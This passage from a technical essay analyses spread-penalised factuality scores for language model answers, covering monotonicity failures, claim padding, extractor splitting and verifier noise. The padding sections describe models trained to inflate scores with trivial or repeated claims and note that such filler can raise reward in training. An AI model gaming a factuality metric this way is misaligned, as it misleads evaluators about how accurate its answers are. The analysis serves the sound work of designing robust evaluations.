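A wholly false answer scores higher than every answer in this range. The range ends at about 6% for $\lambda = 0.25$, 20% for $\lambda = 0.5$, 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 80% for $\lambda = 2$.

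Within part of the range, the score also gets worse as the answer gets better. It reaches its lowest point at

$$P = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\right)$$

which is about 5% for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 15% for $\lambda = 1$. In an answer with twenty claims and $\lambda = 1$, each of the first three true claims lowers the score, and the score does not get back to zero until there are ten.

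The variance penalty is milder. The penalised score is $P - \lambda P(1-P)$, which equals $P^2$ when $\lambda = 1$, so raising the precision always raises the score. Problems arise only when $\lambda > 1$, because an answer with some true claims then scores below zero if its precision is less than $1 - 1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 2$, that threshold is one half.

A mostly false answer may do more damage than a wholly false one, because a few accurate details can make the rest believable, while readers might dismiss a wholly false answer at once. This is some reason to rank the wholly false answer higher, but it depends on whether readers recognise the true details and whether those details lend credit to the false ones, and the formula measures neither. With $\lambda = 1$, the same argument would also have to justify scoring a half-true answer no higher than one with nothing true in it.

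### Verdicts leave the penalty nothing to measure

Once the verdicts are all 0 or 1, the average fixes the standard deviation. Every formula built from the two is therefore a function of precision alone, and it cannot contain any information about the answer that precision lacks. If two ten-claim answers both have seven true claims, every spread penalty gives them the same score. (Dividing by $n-1$ when computing the variance makes the score depend on the number of claims as well, but on nothing else.)

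The penalty can change the spacing of scores or their order. The two formulas that multiply instead of subtracting, $m^2/(m+s)$ and $m\,e^{-2s/m}$, change only the spacing. With verdicts, both increase with precision when it is above zero, so they rank single answers exactly as precision does. The change in spacing can still matter when someone averages scores over many answers. Subtracting the standard deviation changes the order at the low end. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer scores 0 whether none of its claims are true or half of them are.

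This is a problem for a penalty meant to stop many good claims from hiding a few bad ones. Precision already reflects how many claims are bad, and the paracetamol answers showed that variance does not help identify which bad claims matter.

### When better support lowers the score

When support scores are graded, answers with the same average can differ in variance, so they can receive different penalties. Yes-or-no verdicts with average $m$ have variance $m(1-m)$, the largest possible for that average. The variance is the average of the squared scores minus $m^2$. A score between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average of the squares is at most $m$, and the variance is at most $m - m^2 = m(1-m)$.

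Graded scores also make it possible to ask what happens when the evidence for one claim gets slightly better. Raising $x_j$ by a tiny amount raises the average by $1/n$ of that amount. The standard deviation changes by $(x_j - m)/(ns)$ times the same amount, so it goes up if the claim was already above average. Putting the two together, the score changes at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{x_j - m}{s}\right)$$

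This is negative when the claim lies more than $1/\lambda$ standard deviations above the answer's average. Better evidence for an already well-supported claim then lowers the score.

Suppose ten claims all have a support score of 0.5. Someone finds a good source for one of them, and its score rises to 0.9. The average goes up from 0.50 to 0.54, but the standard deviation goes from 0 to 0.12, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the answer's score drops from 0.50 to 0.48.

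How small must $\lambda$ be to rule this out? That depends on how far above the average a single claim can be. If one claim is $d$ above the average, the other $n-1$ claims must together be $d$ below it. Their squared distances add up to at least $d^2/(n-1)$, a minimum they reach when they all have the same score. The variance is therefore at least $d^2/(n-1)$, and $d$ is at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations. So the rule is monotonic for answers with $n$ claims only if

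$$\lambda \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The limit on the weight is 0.5 for five claims, 0.33 for ten, 0.22 for 22 and 0.1 for 101. A weight that is safe for short answers can therefore fail on long ones, as 0.5 did in the example with ten claims.

The corresponding rate for the variance is $\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - 2\lambda(x_j - m)\right)$, which is negative only when the claim's score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the average. Support scores run from 0 to 1, so no claim can score a full point above the average, and the variance rule is monotonic whenever $\lambda \le 1/2$, however many claims there are. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule can fail to be monotonic, even though that weight was harmless for verdicts. For example, if nine claims have a support score of 0 and the tenth rises from 0.6 to 1, the answer's score falls from 0.028 to 0.010.

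The formulas that multiply behave well with verdicts, but they too can lower an answer's score when one claim's score rises. In the earlier example of ten claims at 0.5, raising one claim to 0.6 lowers the answer's score under $m\,e^{-2s/m}$ from 0.50 to 0.45.

### The same objection in economics

Economists call this problem a violation of dominance. One investment dominates another if it pays at least as much in every possible case and more in some, and a rule that ranks the dominated investment higher is hard to defend. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from Maccheroni and colleagues (2009). One investment pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another pays 1, 2, 3 or 5. The second dominates the first, yet the average minus the variance is 1.25 for the first and 0.56 for the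 second, because raising the top payoff adds 0.25 to the average and about 0.94 to the variance.

Maccheroni and colleagues also identified where the rule is safe, which they called its domain of monotonicity. In this domain, no outcome exceeds the average by more than $1/(2\lambda)$ in the notation used here, the same limit derived above for claims. Investment returns have no ceiling, so outside this domain some improvement always lowers the score. Support scores cannot exceed 1, so a small enough weight on the variance is safe for them.

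The objection is older than that example. In *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013), Johnstone and Lindley trace it to the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch, who argued in 1969 that ranking investments by mean and variance was logically absurd. He kept teaching the method but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice".

Johnstone and Lindley illustrate the point with two lottery tickets. One pays 25 or loses 5, and the other pays 45 or loses 5, each with even odds. The averages are 10 and 20, and the standard deviations are 15 and 25. Subtracting the standard deviation with weight $\lambda = 1$ gives both tickets a score of −5, even though the second is better, and any higher weight ranks the first ticket above it. The two equally likely outcomes correspond to two claims, and for $n = 2$ the limit $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ is 1.

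They think Borch went too far, however, and side with a reply that the economist David Baron published in 1977. Ranking by mean and variance does make sense for someone with quadratic utility, whose satisfaction from a payoff $x$ rises to a peak and then falls, provided that no payoff lies beyond the peak. If the peak is at 1, such a person's satisfaction is $2x - x^2$, and its average over all outcomes is

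$$1 - s^2 - (1-m)^2$$

This is 1 minus the total error from the start of the section. Support scores never exceed 1, so they never pass the peak, and better evidence for a claim always raises this quantity. Penalising variance does no harm here because the level error is penalised too, whereas a spread penalty includes only the variance.

Other measures of spread can avoid this problem. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) proves a general condition under which a rule combining an average with a measure of deviation is monotonic. Roughly, the deviation must never exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the average and the worst outcome. The standard deviation fails this test. If one claim out of $n$ scores 1 and the rest score 0, the worst claims are only $1/n$ below the average, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times that distance. This ratio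 grows without limit as claims are added, so no positive weight on the standard deviation meets the condition for every answer length.

The mean absolute deviation, which averages the distances from the mean without squaring them, passes the test. In the same example, it is always less than twice the distance to the worst claim, and a weight of up to 1/2 is safe for any number of claims.

Variance remains popular in theory partly because the variances of independent gambles add up. But *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that the plain average is the only valuation of bounded gambles that respects dominance and values independent gambles together at the sum of their separate values. Mean-variance rules keep this additivity but violate dominance. For a single answer this looks like a poor choice, since an evaluator has little need to add up independent gambles and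 good reason to want better evidence to improve the score.

Ding proves that VB-Score's average over readings of a question is monotonic, meaning that it rises when a system improves, but the proof does not cover the variance-penalised score.

### Ten doubtful claims against eight good ones

A rule can pass the dominance test and still rank answers questionably when neither dominates the other. Suppose answer A has ten claims, each with a support score of 0.62, and answer B has eight claims at 0.95 and two at 0.05. B's average is 0.77 and its standard deviation is 0.36.

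| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Variance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Variance, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The ranking flips at a weight of about 0.42 if the penalty uses the standard deviation, and about 1.16 if it uses the variance. Between these weights, the choice of measure determines which answer ranks higher, and a designer who chose one for convenience would probably not notice this effect.

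If the support scores are calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.62 are true 62% of the time, A should have about 6.2 true claims and B about 7.7. B is also easier to repair, because an editor would know which two claims to remove, whereas every claim in A is doubtful. A's advantage is that none of its claims is almost certainly false. If B's two bad claims concerned a drug's maximum dose and its interactions, a doctor might reasonably prefer A.

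Turning the support scores into verdicts doesn't resolve this, because the ranking depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of A's claims count as supported, and A beats B on precision, 1 to 0.8. At 0.7, none of A's claims count as supported, and A loses, 0 to 0.8.

A also has the lower total squared error, at 0.14 against 0.18 for B, because squaring gives more weight to B's two large errors, so preferring A is not in itself a mistake. But the size of the spread penalty should worry an evaluator. It is zero for A because all of A's claims have the same score, and it would also be zero if they all scored 0.05.

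### Smaller weights, clipping and caps

The simplest repair is a smaller $\lambda$, which works but leaves a rather weak penalty. At the largest safe weight for the standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, one false claim in an otherwise true answer lowers the score by $1/n$ through the average and another $1/n$ through the penalty. An answer with 22 claims and one error would score 0.91 instead of 0.95. Doubling the deduction for an isolated error may be sensible, but the weight has to change with the number of claims, and the penalty can never exceed 0.11 for an answer with 22 claims.

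If the penalty uses the variance, a fixed weight of 1/2 is safe for answers of any length. The penalty is largest when half the claims are true, and even then it is only 0.125. A single error among 22 claims lowers the score by only about 0.02 more than it lowers the average.

Clipping replaces negative scores with zero, so a wholly false answer ties with the answers it would otherwise beat. Clipping does not fix reversals above zero. The answer whose score dropped from 0.50 to 0.48 after someone found a better source would still drop.

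Maccheroni and colleagues proposed a more careful repair, which amounts to capping the highest outcomes before computing the mean and variance. In their example, the cap is 2.5 for both investments. Both then count as paying 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, so the better investment ties with the other instead of scoring lower. Wang and colleagues object to this tie, and their version guarantees a minimum credit for every improvement. Applied to claims, with a minimum credit of 0.2, raising one claim's support score by 0.5 in a ten-claim answer would add at least 0.2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.01 to the score.

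That solves the dominance problem. But if every claim in an answer scores 0.05, none is above the average, so there is nothing to cap. The variance is also zero, so the answer still receives no penalty.

### Counting only the claims below average

Ordinary variance treats a claim far above the average like one far below it, which seems perverse when the aim is to catch bad claims. A natural change is to measure only the downside:

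$$s_- = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i < m}(m - x_i)^2}$$

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, call this the standard semideviation. They prove that subtracting it from the average with a weight of up to 1 never ranks an investment above another that dominates it, even if dominance means only that every cautious investor who prefers more money to less would choose the dominant one. For the ordinary standard deviation, they found a safe weight only when outcomes are spread symmetrically around the average, or when there is a limit to how many standard deviations above the average an outcome can lie. The support scores in an answer need not be symmetric, but with $n$ claims no score can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average, which gives the same bound as before.

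A score penalised by the semideviation stays monotonic at weights far too large for the standard deviation, so a better source for an already good claim can no longer lower the score. With yes-or-no verdicts and a weight of 1, the score is $P(1-\sqrt{1-P})$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $P$ does.

The reference point is still the answer's own average, though, and each further false claim lowers it. With verdicts, the penalty is $P\sqrt{1-P}$, which is largest when a third of the claims are false and shrinks as more claims are false. In a ten-claim answer, it is 0.38 with seven true claims, 0.25 with three, 0.09 with one and 0 with none.

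Answer A still ranks above answer B when the penalty uses the semideviation. B's semideviation is 0.32, so with a weight of 0.5, B scores 0.61 and A scores 0.62.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński knew that risk could instead be measured against a fixed target that doesn't move with the average. They credit R. Burr Porter with showing in 1974 that one such measure is consistent with dominance, and Peter Fishburn with extending the idea in 1977. They preferred deviations from the mean because a risk measure paired with an expected return should account for every outcome below that return. This is reasonable for investors, who may have no particular target in mind, but an evaluator of factual claims does have one.

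### Shortfall below a fixed standard

The best-developed measures of this kind come from research on poverty. In the late 1970s, Erik Thorbecke wanted to measure food poverty in Kenya in a way that reflected both how many people were poor and how poor they were. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) revisit the resulting formula in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*. The formula takes the gap between each poor person's income and the poverty line, as a share of the line, and raises it to a chosen power. It then averages the results over the whole population, counting everyone above the line as zero.

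For claims, the poverty line becomes a standard $z$ that each support score should reach:

$$L_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i < z}\left(\frac{z - x_i}{z}\right)^a$$

With $a = 0$, this is the share of claims below the standard. Evaluators who use a cut-off to turn support scores into verdicts already compute it, because precision is 1 minus this share. With $a = 1$, it is the average gap, so a claim that barely misses the standard adds less to it than a claim with no support. With $a = 2$, a gap twice as large counts four times as much.

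Take a standard of 0.8, and add an answer C whose ten claims all score 0.05:

| Answer | Average | Standard deviation | Semideviation | Average gap, $L_1$ | Average squared gap, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten claims at 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| B: eight at 0.95, two at 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| C: ten claims at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Among these measures, only the gaps penalise C for being uniformly false. Subtracting half the average squared gap from the average gives 0.59 for A, 0.68 for B and −0.39 for C. C's negative score is not a problem here, because C should rank below the others.

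This rule is monotonic at any weight, because better support for a claim raises the average and never widens the gap. Foster and colleagues describe the equivalent requirement for poverty measures, which the economist Amartya Sen set out in 1976. Measured poverty must rise when a poor person's income falls. Sen also required it to rise when a poor person gives money to someone who is less poor but still below the line, even though the total gap is unchanged. The squared gap meets this second requirement, so it penalises spread, but only among the claims that fail the standard.

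Foster and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the squared gap into parts:

$$L_2 = H\left[I^2 + (1-I)^2C^2\right]$$

$H$ is the share of claims below the standard, $I$ is their average gap, and $C$ is the coefficient of variation of their support scores. $I^2$ measures how far the failing claims fall short on average, and the term with $C^2$ measures how much their scores vary. If the standard is 1, every imperfect claim fails and the expression reduces to $(1-m)^2 + s^2$, the same split between level and spread as before.

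The choice between a fixed standard and the answer's own average also resembles one in debates about poverty. A UN Statistics Division chapter on poverty measures distinguishes a fixed poverty line from one that moves with a statistic such as the median income. If every income in a country halved overnight, the share of people earning less than half the median would stay the same. A factuality score that measures deviations from the answer's own average has a more extreme version of this problem, because its penalty shrinks as all the claims get worse together.

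A fixed standard requires someone to choose $z$, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. All of A's claims pass with a standard of 0.6, and all of them fail with 0.8. The squared gap is less sensitive to the choice than the share of failing claims, since A's charge rises only from 0 to 0.05 while the share rises from 0 to 1. The exponent also matters, because the average gap is larger for A but the average squared gap is larger for B. Choosing the exponent therefore means deciding how many small doubts are as bad as one near-certain error.

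The standard also has to suit the verifier. If a verifier rarely gives more than 0.7, even to claims with excellent evidence, nearly every answer would look deficient against a standard of 0.8. With yes-or-no verdicts, the repair adds no information beyond $P$, because every gap is either 0 or 1 and $L_a$ equals $1-P$ whatever the exponent.

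## What the algebra shows for claim lists and benchmark averages

A benchmark averages the scores of many answers. Each score depends on which claims the model included, how the extractor split them and what scale the verifier used. Any of these can change a spread-penalised score while the facts stay the same. Calculations without a named source are derived from the formulas, not taken from published results.

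### Half-true answers against all-or-nothing answers

Suppose two models each answer ten questions with ten claims per answer, and each model gets 50 of its 100 claims right. Model X gets five claims right in every answer, while model Y gets every claim right in five answers and every claim wrong in the other five. Both have an average precision of 0.5, but if the score subtracts the variance among the claims within each answer, with $\lambda = 1$, model X averages 0.25 and model Y averages 0.50.

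The reason is the law of total variance, which splits the variance of a pooled set of numbers into the average variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Here the groups are the answers. With $N$ answers, $P_j$ as the precision of answer $j$ and $\bar P$ as the average precision, it reads

$$\bar P(1-\bar P) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j P_j(1-P_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (P_j-\bar P)^2$$

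The left side is 0.25 for both models. For X, all of that variance lies within answers, and for Y it all lies between them. The penalty applies only to the part within answers. Writing $B$ for the part between answers, the benchmark average is

$$\bar P - \lambda\bar P(1-\bar P) + \lambda B$$

so at a given precision, a model scores higher the more its answers differ from each other.

Researchers already use this law to measure noise in language model benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into a part from differences in question difficulty and a part from the model answering the same question differently each time. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third part for changes in how the question is worded, and neither paper subtracts any of these parts from a score.

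The reward for differing answers can outweigh a large gap in accuracy:

| Ten answers with ten claims each | True claims | Average precision | Variance, $\lambda = 1$ | Standard deviation, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60% true | 60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| All 50% true (X) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Five wholly true, five wholly false (Y) | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Four wholly true, six wholly false | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
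| Two wholly true, eight wholly false | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the standard deviation, a model with 20 true claims beats one with 60.

An evaluator could reasonably prefer Y to X if a single error makes an answer useless to its reader, since Y gives five usable answers and X gives none. But that evaluator could instead report the share of answers without errors, which is much easier to interpret. A hospital that wants to avoid terrible answers would prefer X, since Y produces five of them. X and Y tie at 0.25 if the score also subtracts the variance between answers, with the same weight, or if it pools all 100 claims and computes one penalty for the whole benchmark.

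The comparison assumes that all answers have the same number of claims. The equation still holds when the numbers differ if every answer counts equally, but $\bar P$ is then no longer the share of all claims that are true. A model that gives one wholly true answer with twenty claims and one wholly false answer with five has an average precision of 0.5, although 80% of its claims are true. Plain averages without a variance penalty have the same ambiguity.

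Unlike plain precision, the penalised score also depends on answer length. Suppose each claim independently has an even chance of being true. The expected variance within an answer of $n$ claims is then $0.25(n-1)/n$, which is lower for short answers because they are more likely to be all true or all false by chance. With $\lambda = 1$, the model's expected average score is 0.375 on a benchmark of two-claim answers and about 0.26 on one of twenty-claim answers, although its expected precision is 0.5 on both.

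### Padding an answer with trivial truths

A longer biography of Ada Lindqvist might contain six true claims and four false ones. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean gives it a score of 0.36. Adding ten claims that nobody would dispute, such as "Ada Lindqvist was a person" and "Ada Lindqvist had parents", makes sixteen of the twenty claims true and raises the score to 0.60.

Plain precision also rises, from 0.6 to 0.8, so the penalty didn't create this problem. The penalty does make the gain slightly larger, 0.24 instead of 0.20, because the truisms lower the spread as well as raising the average. With $\lambda = 1$, the gain is 0.29. F1@K does worse than either score because each truism also counts towards completeness. With $K = 20$, the same padding doubles F1@K from 0.40 to 0.80.

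With verdicts, a changed claim list can affect the penalised score only through precision, so one formula covers every case. For a small change in $P$, the score changes by

$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{2P-1}{2\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

times as much. This factor is above 1 when more than half the claims are true and below 1 when fewer are. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is 1.1 at a precision of 0.6, 1.7 at 0.9 and only 0.3 at 0.1.

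The penalty therefore somewhat limits how much padding helps a low-scoring answer. Adding ten truisms to a wholly false ten-claim answer raises its precision to 0.50 but its penalised score only to 0.25. The penalty also makes very high scores harder to reach by padding. To raise the Lindqvist biography to 0.9, a model would need to add 30 truisms under precision and 159 under the penalised score.

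When precision is low, adding false claims can also raise the score. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer with one true claim in ten scores −0.20, and ten more false claims raise it to −0.17. Adding a false claim never raises a plain average.

### CORE and later filters

The best-known demonstration that padding works on precision is Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*. They trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies in one of two bad styles. One style stuck to obvious facts and the other repeated easy facts in new words. Here are the FActScores for Mistral, along with the scores after their remedy, which is also called CORE:

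| Biographies | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |

GPT-2 scored 82.2% on FActScore by writing obvious facts, well above Mistral's normal biographies, and CORE cut that score to 0.68%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in normal biographies, then added sentences from the padding models. With enough padding, the falsified versions outscored the originals on FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

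CORE sits between extraction and verification and chooses which claims to count. It drops repetition by never keeping two claims if one of them follows from the other. Among the sets that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest total weight, where a claim's weight is

$$w = -\log p$$

and $p$ is the claim's estimated probability given only truisms such as "this is a person". A claim with a 90% chance of being true of any person has a weight of about 0.1, while one with a 1% chance has a weight of 4.6. The selected claims must also mostly follow from the original text, since extractors sometimes invent things.

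If CORE removed all ten truisms from the Lindqvist biography, its score would go back to 0.36. But CORE relies on other models to assess which claims follow from which, and it also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, from 83.4% to 71.3% on medical questions checked with SAFE. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that CORE protects against every kind of padding. An off-topic fact can be both new and surprising, so catching it requires the separate relevance check that CORE offers.

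Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of biographies from each method that wrote long answers. One model, asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate, and VeriScore counted these claims as supported. In another biography, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice because the extractor had listed it in two nearly identical forms. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a set of general factual prompts. These figures are upper limits because the filter also removed some claims that people considered relevant. Such filler can also raise a model's reward in training.

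Some newer benchmarks do filter claims. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) drops irrelevant facts and then redundant ones before computing precision. It checks for redundancy within each sentence, so a fact that a model repeats in a later sentence could still count twice. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, uses a model to look for duplicates across the whole document, including claims that another claim fully covers.

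Padding can also be unintentional. Wanner and colleagues falsified the key fact in answers, then tracked precision claim by claim. Precision was around 60% near the start, where the false answer appeared, and rose as true side details accumulated.

### Splitting and merging claims

The extractor can change a score even if the model's text stays fixed. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, nine true and one false, and the extractor starts out with one claim per sentence. Other ways of dividing the same text give different scores:

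| What the extractor does | True claims | Precision | Standard deviation, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Splits the false sentence into two true claims and a false one | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Splits the false sentence into three false claims | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Merges the false sentence with two true ones | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

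Uneven splitting of claims makes precision vary by 0.17 and the penalised score by 0.25. This is another weakness of plain averages that the penalty magnifies when most claims are true. Splitting every claim into the same number of parts, with the same verdicts, would change neither score.

*CREDENCE* (2026) has a real counterpart to the table's second row, a false claim that the gene variant APOE4 has two effects on neurons and thereby causes some of them to degenerate. The evidence supported both effects but contradicted the part about degeneration. As a single claim it should get a 0, while its three parts have a precision of 2/3. The verifier accepted the whole claim and rejected the false part only when it checked that part alone.

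*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) argues for finer scoring. In its example, a sentence gives France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim fail. TriQua counts the population figure, the year and the exclusion as three units, so only the year would fail. It then merges repeated units, because a sentence about two trophies Ronaldo won at Corinthians can otherwise yield "played for Corinthians" twice.

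Liu and colleagues compared these choices with human scores for 157 biographies. With their main model, the average error was 0.092 when they scored whole claims, 0.085 when they split the claims into parts but kept duplicates, and 0.082 when they split the claims and removed duplicates. The order was the same with four other models. This is decent evidence for removing duplicates but weaker evidence for splitting, because the human scores were also shares of atomic facts and so favour a method that counts small units.

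Claims can also be split too far. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example of a bad split in which "James was born in 1998" becomes "James was born" and "1998 exists". If an extractor did this to Lindqvist's false birth year, two trivially true claims would replace the error. Her original five-claim biography would go from three true claims out of five to five out of six, and its score with half the standard deviation subtracted would rise from 0.36 to 0.65.

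Extractors differ enough for this to matter. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the number of claims left after filtering ranged from 7,158 for VeriScore to 16,263 for DnD. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore is sensitive to how an evaluator splits the text, and that a higher score does not mean a better split. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the effect of finer splitting differs between verifiers, so no single level of detail suits them all.

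### Confident, cautious and noisy verifiers

Now keep the claim list fixed and change the verifier. An answer has ten claims, five of them supported, and every verifier below except the last separates the supported claims from the others perfectly:

| Support scores | Average | Standard deviation | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
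| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 for every claim | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first three verifiers give the same verdict on every claim, but the answer's score ranges from 0.25 to 0.45. The highest score comes from the verifier that rates every claim the same.

The averages match only because exactly half of the claims have support. If eight of the ten do, the 0.9-and-0.1 verifier gives an average of 0.74 and the 0.6-and-0.4 verifier gives 0.56, so plain averages also depend on the scale. The penalty has the opposite effect, because it takes more from the 0.9-and-0.1 verifier's average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that verifier still gives the higher score, 0.58 against 0.52, but with $\lambda = 1$ it gives the lower one, 0.42 against 0.48.

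Calibration does not remove the problem. If the support scores are calibrated, the law of total variance splits the variance of a randomly chosen claim's truth value into the spread of the scores and the average of $x(1-x)$, which measures the doubt that remains about each claim. The confident verifier has 0.16 of spread and 0.09 of doubt, while the cautious one has 0.01 and 0.24, so both total 0.25. A spread penalty counts only the first part, so it penalises the cautious verifier's scores less even though they leave more doubt. Adding the second part would fix this, but the total is always $m(1-m)$, so the penalty would again add no information beyond the average.

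Random verifier error inflates the penalty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the standard rule that the variances of independent sources of error add up, and the same rule applies to claims. Suppose every claim in a long answer deserves a support score of 0.7, but the verifier's scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plain average stays at about 0.7 because the errors cancel, but with $\lambda = 1$ the penalised score drops to about 0.6 because the errors widen the spread. Noise lowers the penalised score most when the claims deserve similar scores. If the deserved scores already had a standard deviation of 0.4, the same noise would raise that standard deviation only to 0.41.

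Averaging four independent runs of the verifier halves the noise and brings the answer's score back up to about 0.65. With yes-or-no verdicts, errors do not cancel as fully, even in the plain average. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims gives a long, perfect answer a precision of about 0.95, which drops to 0.84 when half the standard deviation is subtracted.

An error shared by every claim shifts the average but leaves the spread unchanged. If a verifier scores every claim 0.2 too low, perhaps because its source is out of date, the average falls by 0.2.

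## Tests of spread-penalised scores and comparisons of aggregation rules

Algebra shows which answers a spread penalty would misrank, but experiments are needed to find out how often such answers occur and whether readers would object to the ranking. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a penalty for spread across claims. The nearest evidence comes from scores that penalise other kinds of spread and from studies that compared plain averaging with other aggregation rules.

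### VB-Score on thirty questions

Ding designed VB-Score for situations where nobody has the right answers to compare with, such as a company merging customer records from several vendors. A request about "Dr. John Smith" could refer to several people. The method lists the plausible readings of the request and gives each one a probability. A reading counts as a success if at least one of the system's responses is about it. The expected success $E$ is the total probability of the successful readings, and the score is

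$$\text{VB} = E - \alpha\sqrt{E(1-E)}$$

Suppose three doctors fit the request, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system returns pages about the first two. Then $E$ is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.4, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 0.6.

The spread here is over readings of the question, not over claims in an answer. The calculation also includes no check on whether a response is true, so a system that returned false information about all three doctors would have an expected success of 1 and a perfect score.

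Ding tested the score on one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with ten questions from each of three datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, the Winograd Schema Challenge covers what pronouns refer to, and ARC-Challenge covers science. Each question had three readings, and Ding repeated the procedure 20 times per question with $\alpha = 0.5$. Accuracy, in the last column, is the share of answers that matched a single reference answer.

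| Dataset | Expected success | VB-Score | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.445 to 0.986 | 0.000 |
| Winograd | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.664 to 0.881 | 1.000 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 | 1.000 |

Ding's interpretation focuses on Winograd, where every answer was correct but the score was only 0.772. Ding takes the low score as a sign that the model's responses were inconsistent across readings, which the accuracy figure did not show. Ding does not discuss the zero for TruthfulQA.

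That zero is weak evidence that the score rewards consistency over truth. A correct answer can fail to match the reference answer because it is worded differently, and GPT-4.1 mini is unlikely to have got all ten questions wrong. Ten false answers could score 0.715 under the formula, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

The Winograd result has a different problem, which is that a model may lose points on a correct answer for neglecting a reading that no sensible person would choose. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", grammar allows "it" to mean the trophy or the suitcase, but common sense leaves only the trophy. Ding defines the task to exclude questions with a definite right answer, on the grounds that they need no measure of robustness, but all three datasets consist of questions with reference answers.

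The averages in the table also fit a simple pattern in which each question's three readings are equally likely and the model covers all three on some questions and two on the rest. For TruthfulQA, five questions of each kind would give an expected success of 0.833 and a VB-Score of 0.715. For Winograd, six questions with full coverage and four with one missed reading would give 0.867 and 0.772. The whole gap between the two datasets would then come from one missed reading on one question.

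The penalty did little except enlarge each dataset's shortfall from 1. Expected success falls short by 0.167 on TruthfulQA and 0.133 on Winograd. VB-Score falls short by 0.285 and 0.228, which is 1.71 times as much in both cases, so the two measures rank the datasets identically. Ding cites the gap between VB-Score and expected success as evidence that the penalty captures robustness, but subtracting the penalty guarantees a gap whenever expected success is between 0 and 1. The formula also guarantees the result Ding got by varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, where the score fell steadily on the two datasets with some spread and stayed at 1 on ARC-Challenge.

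Ding also reports that the model's responses varied most on TruthfulQA and least on ARC-Challenge, which matches the order of the interval widths. With three datasets, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

Ding presents all this as an illustration, and acknowledges that the study tested a single model, that ARC-Challenge was too easy, and that nobody checked the automatic matching of responses to readings against human judgement. The TruthfulQA interval covers more than half of the scale and contains the Winograd interval, so the test can't establish that the two datasets differ.

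Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026) also use the name VB-Score in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, where it stands for "Verification-Based". Their score is a weighted sum of four quality measures for medical answers and has no spread penalty.

### What VB-Score's theorems prove

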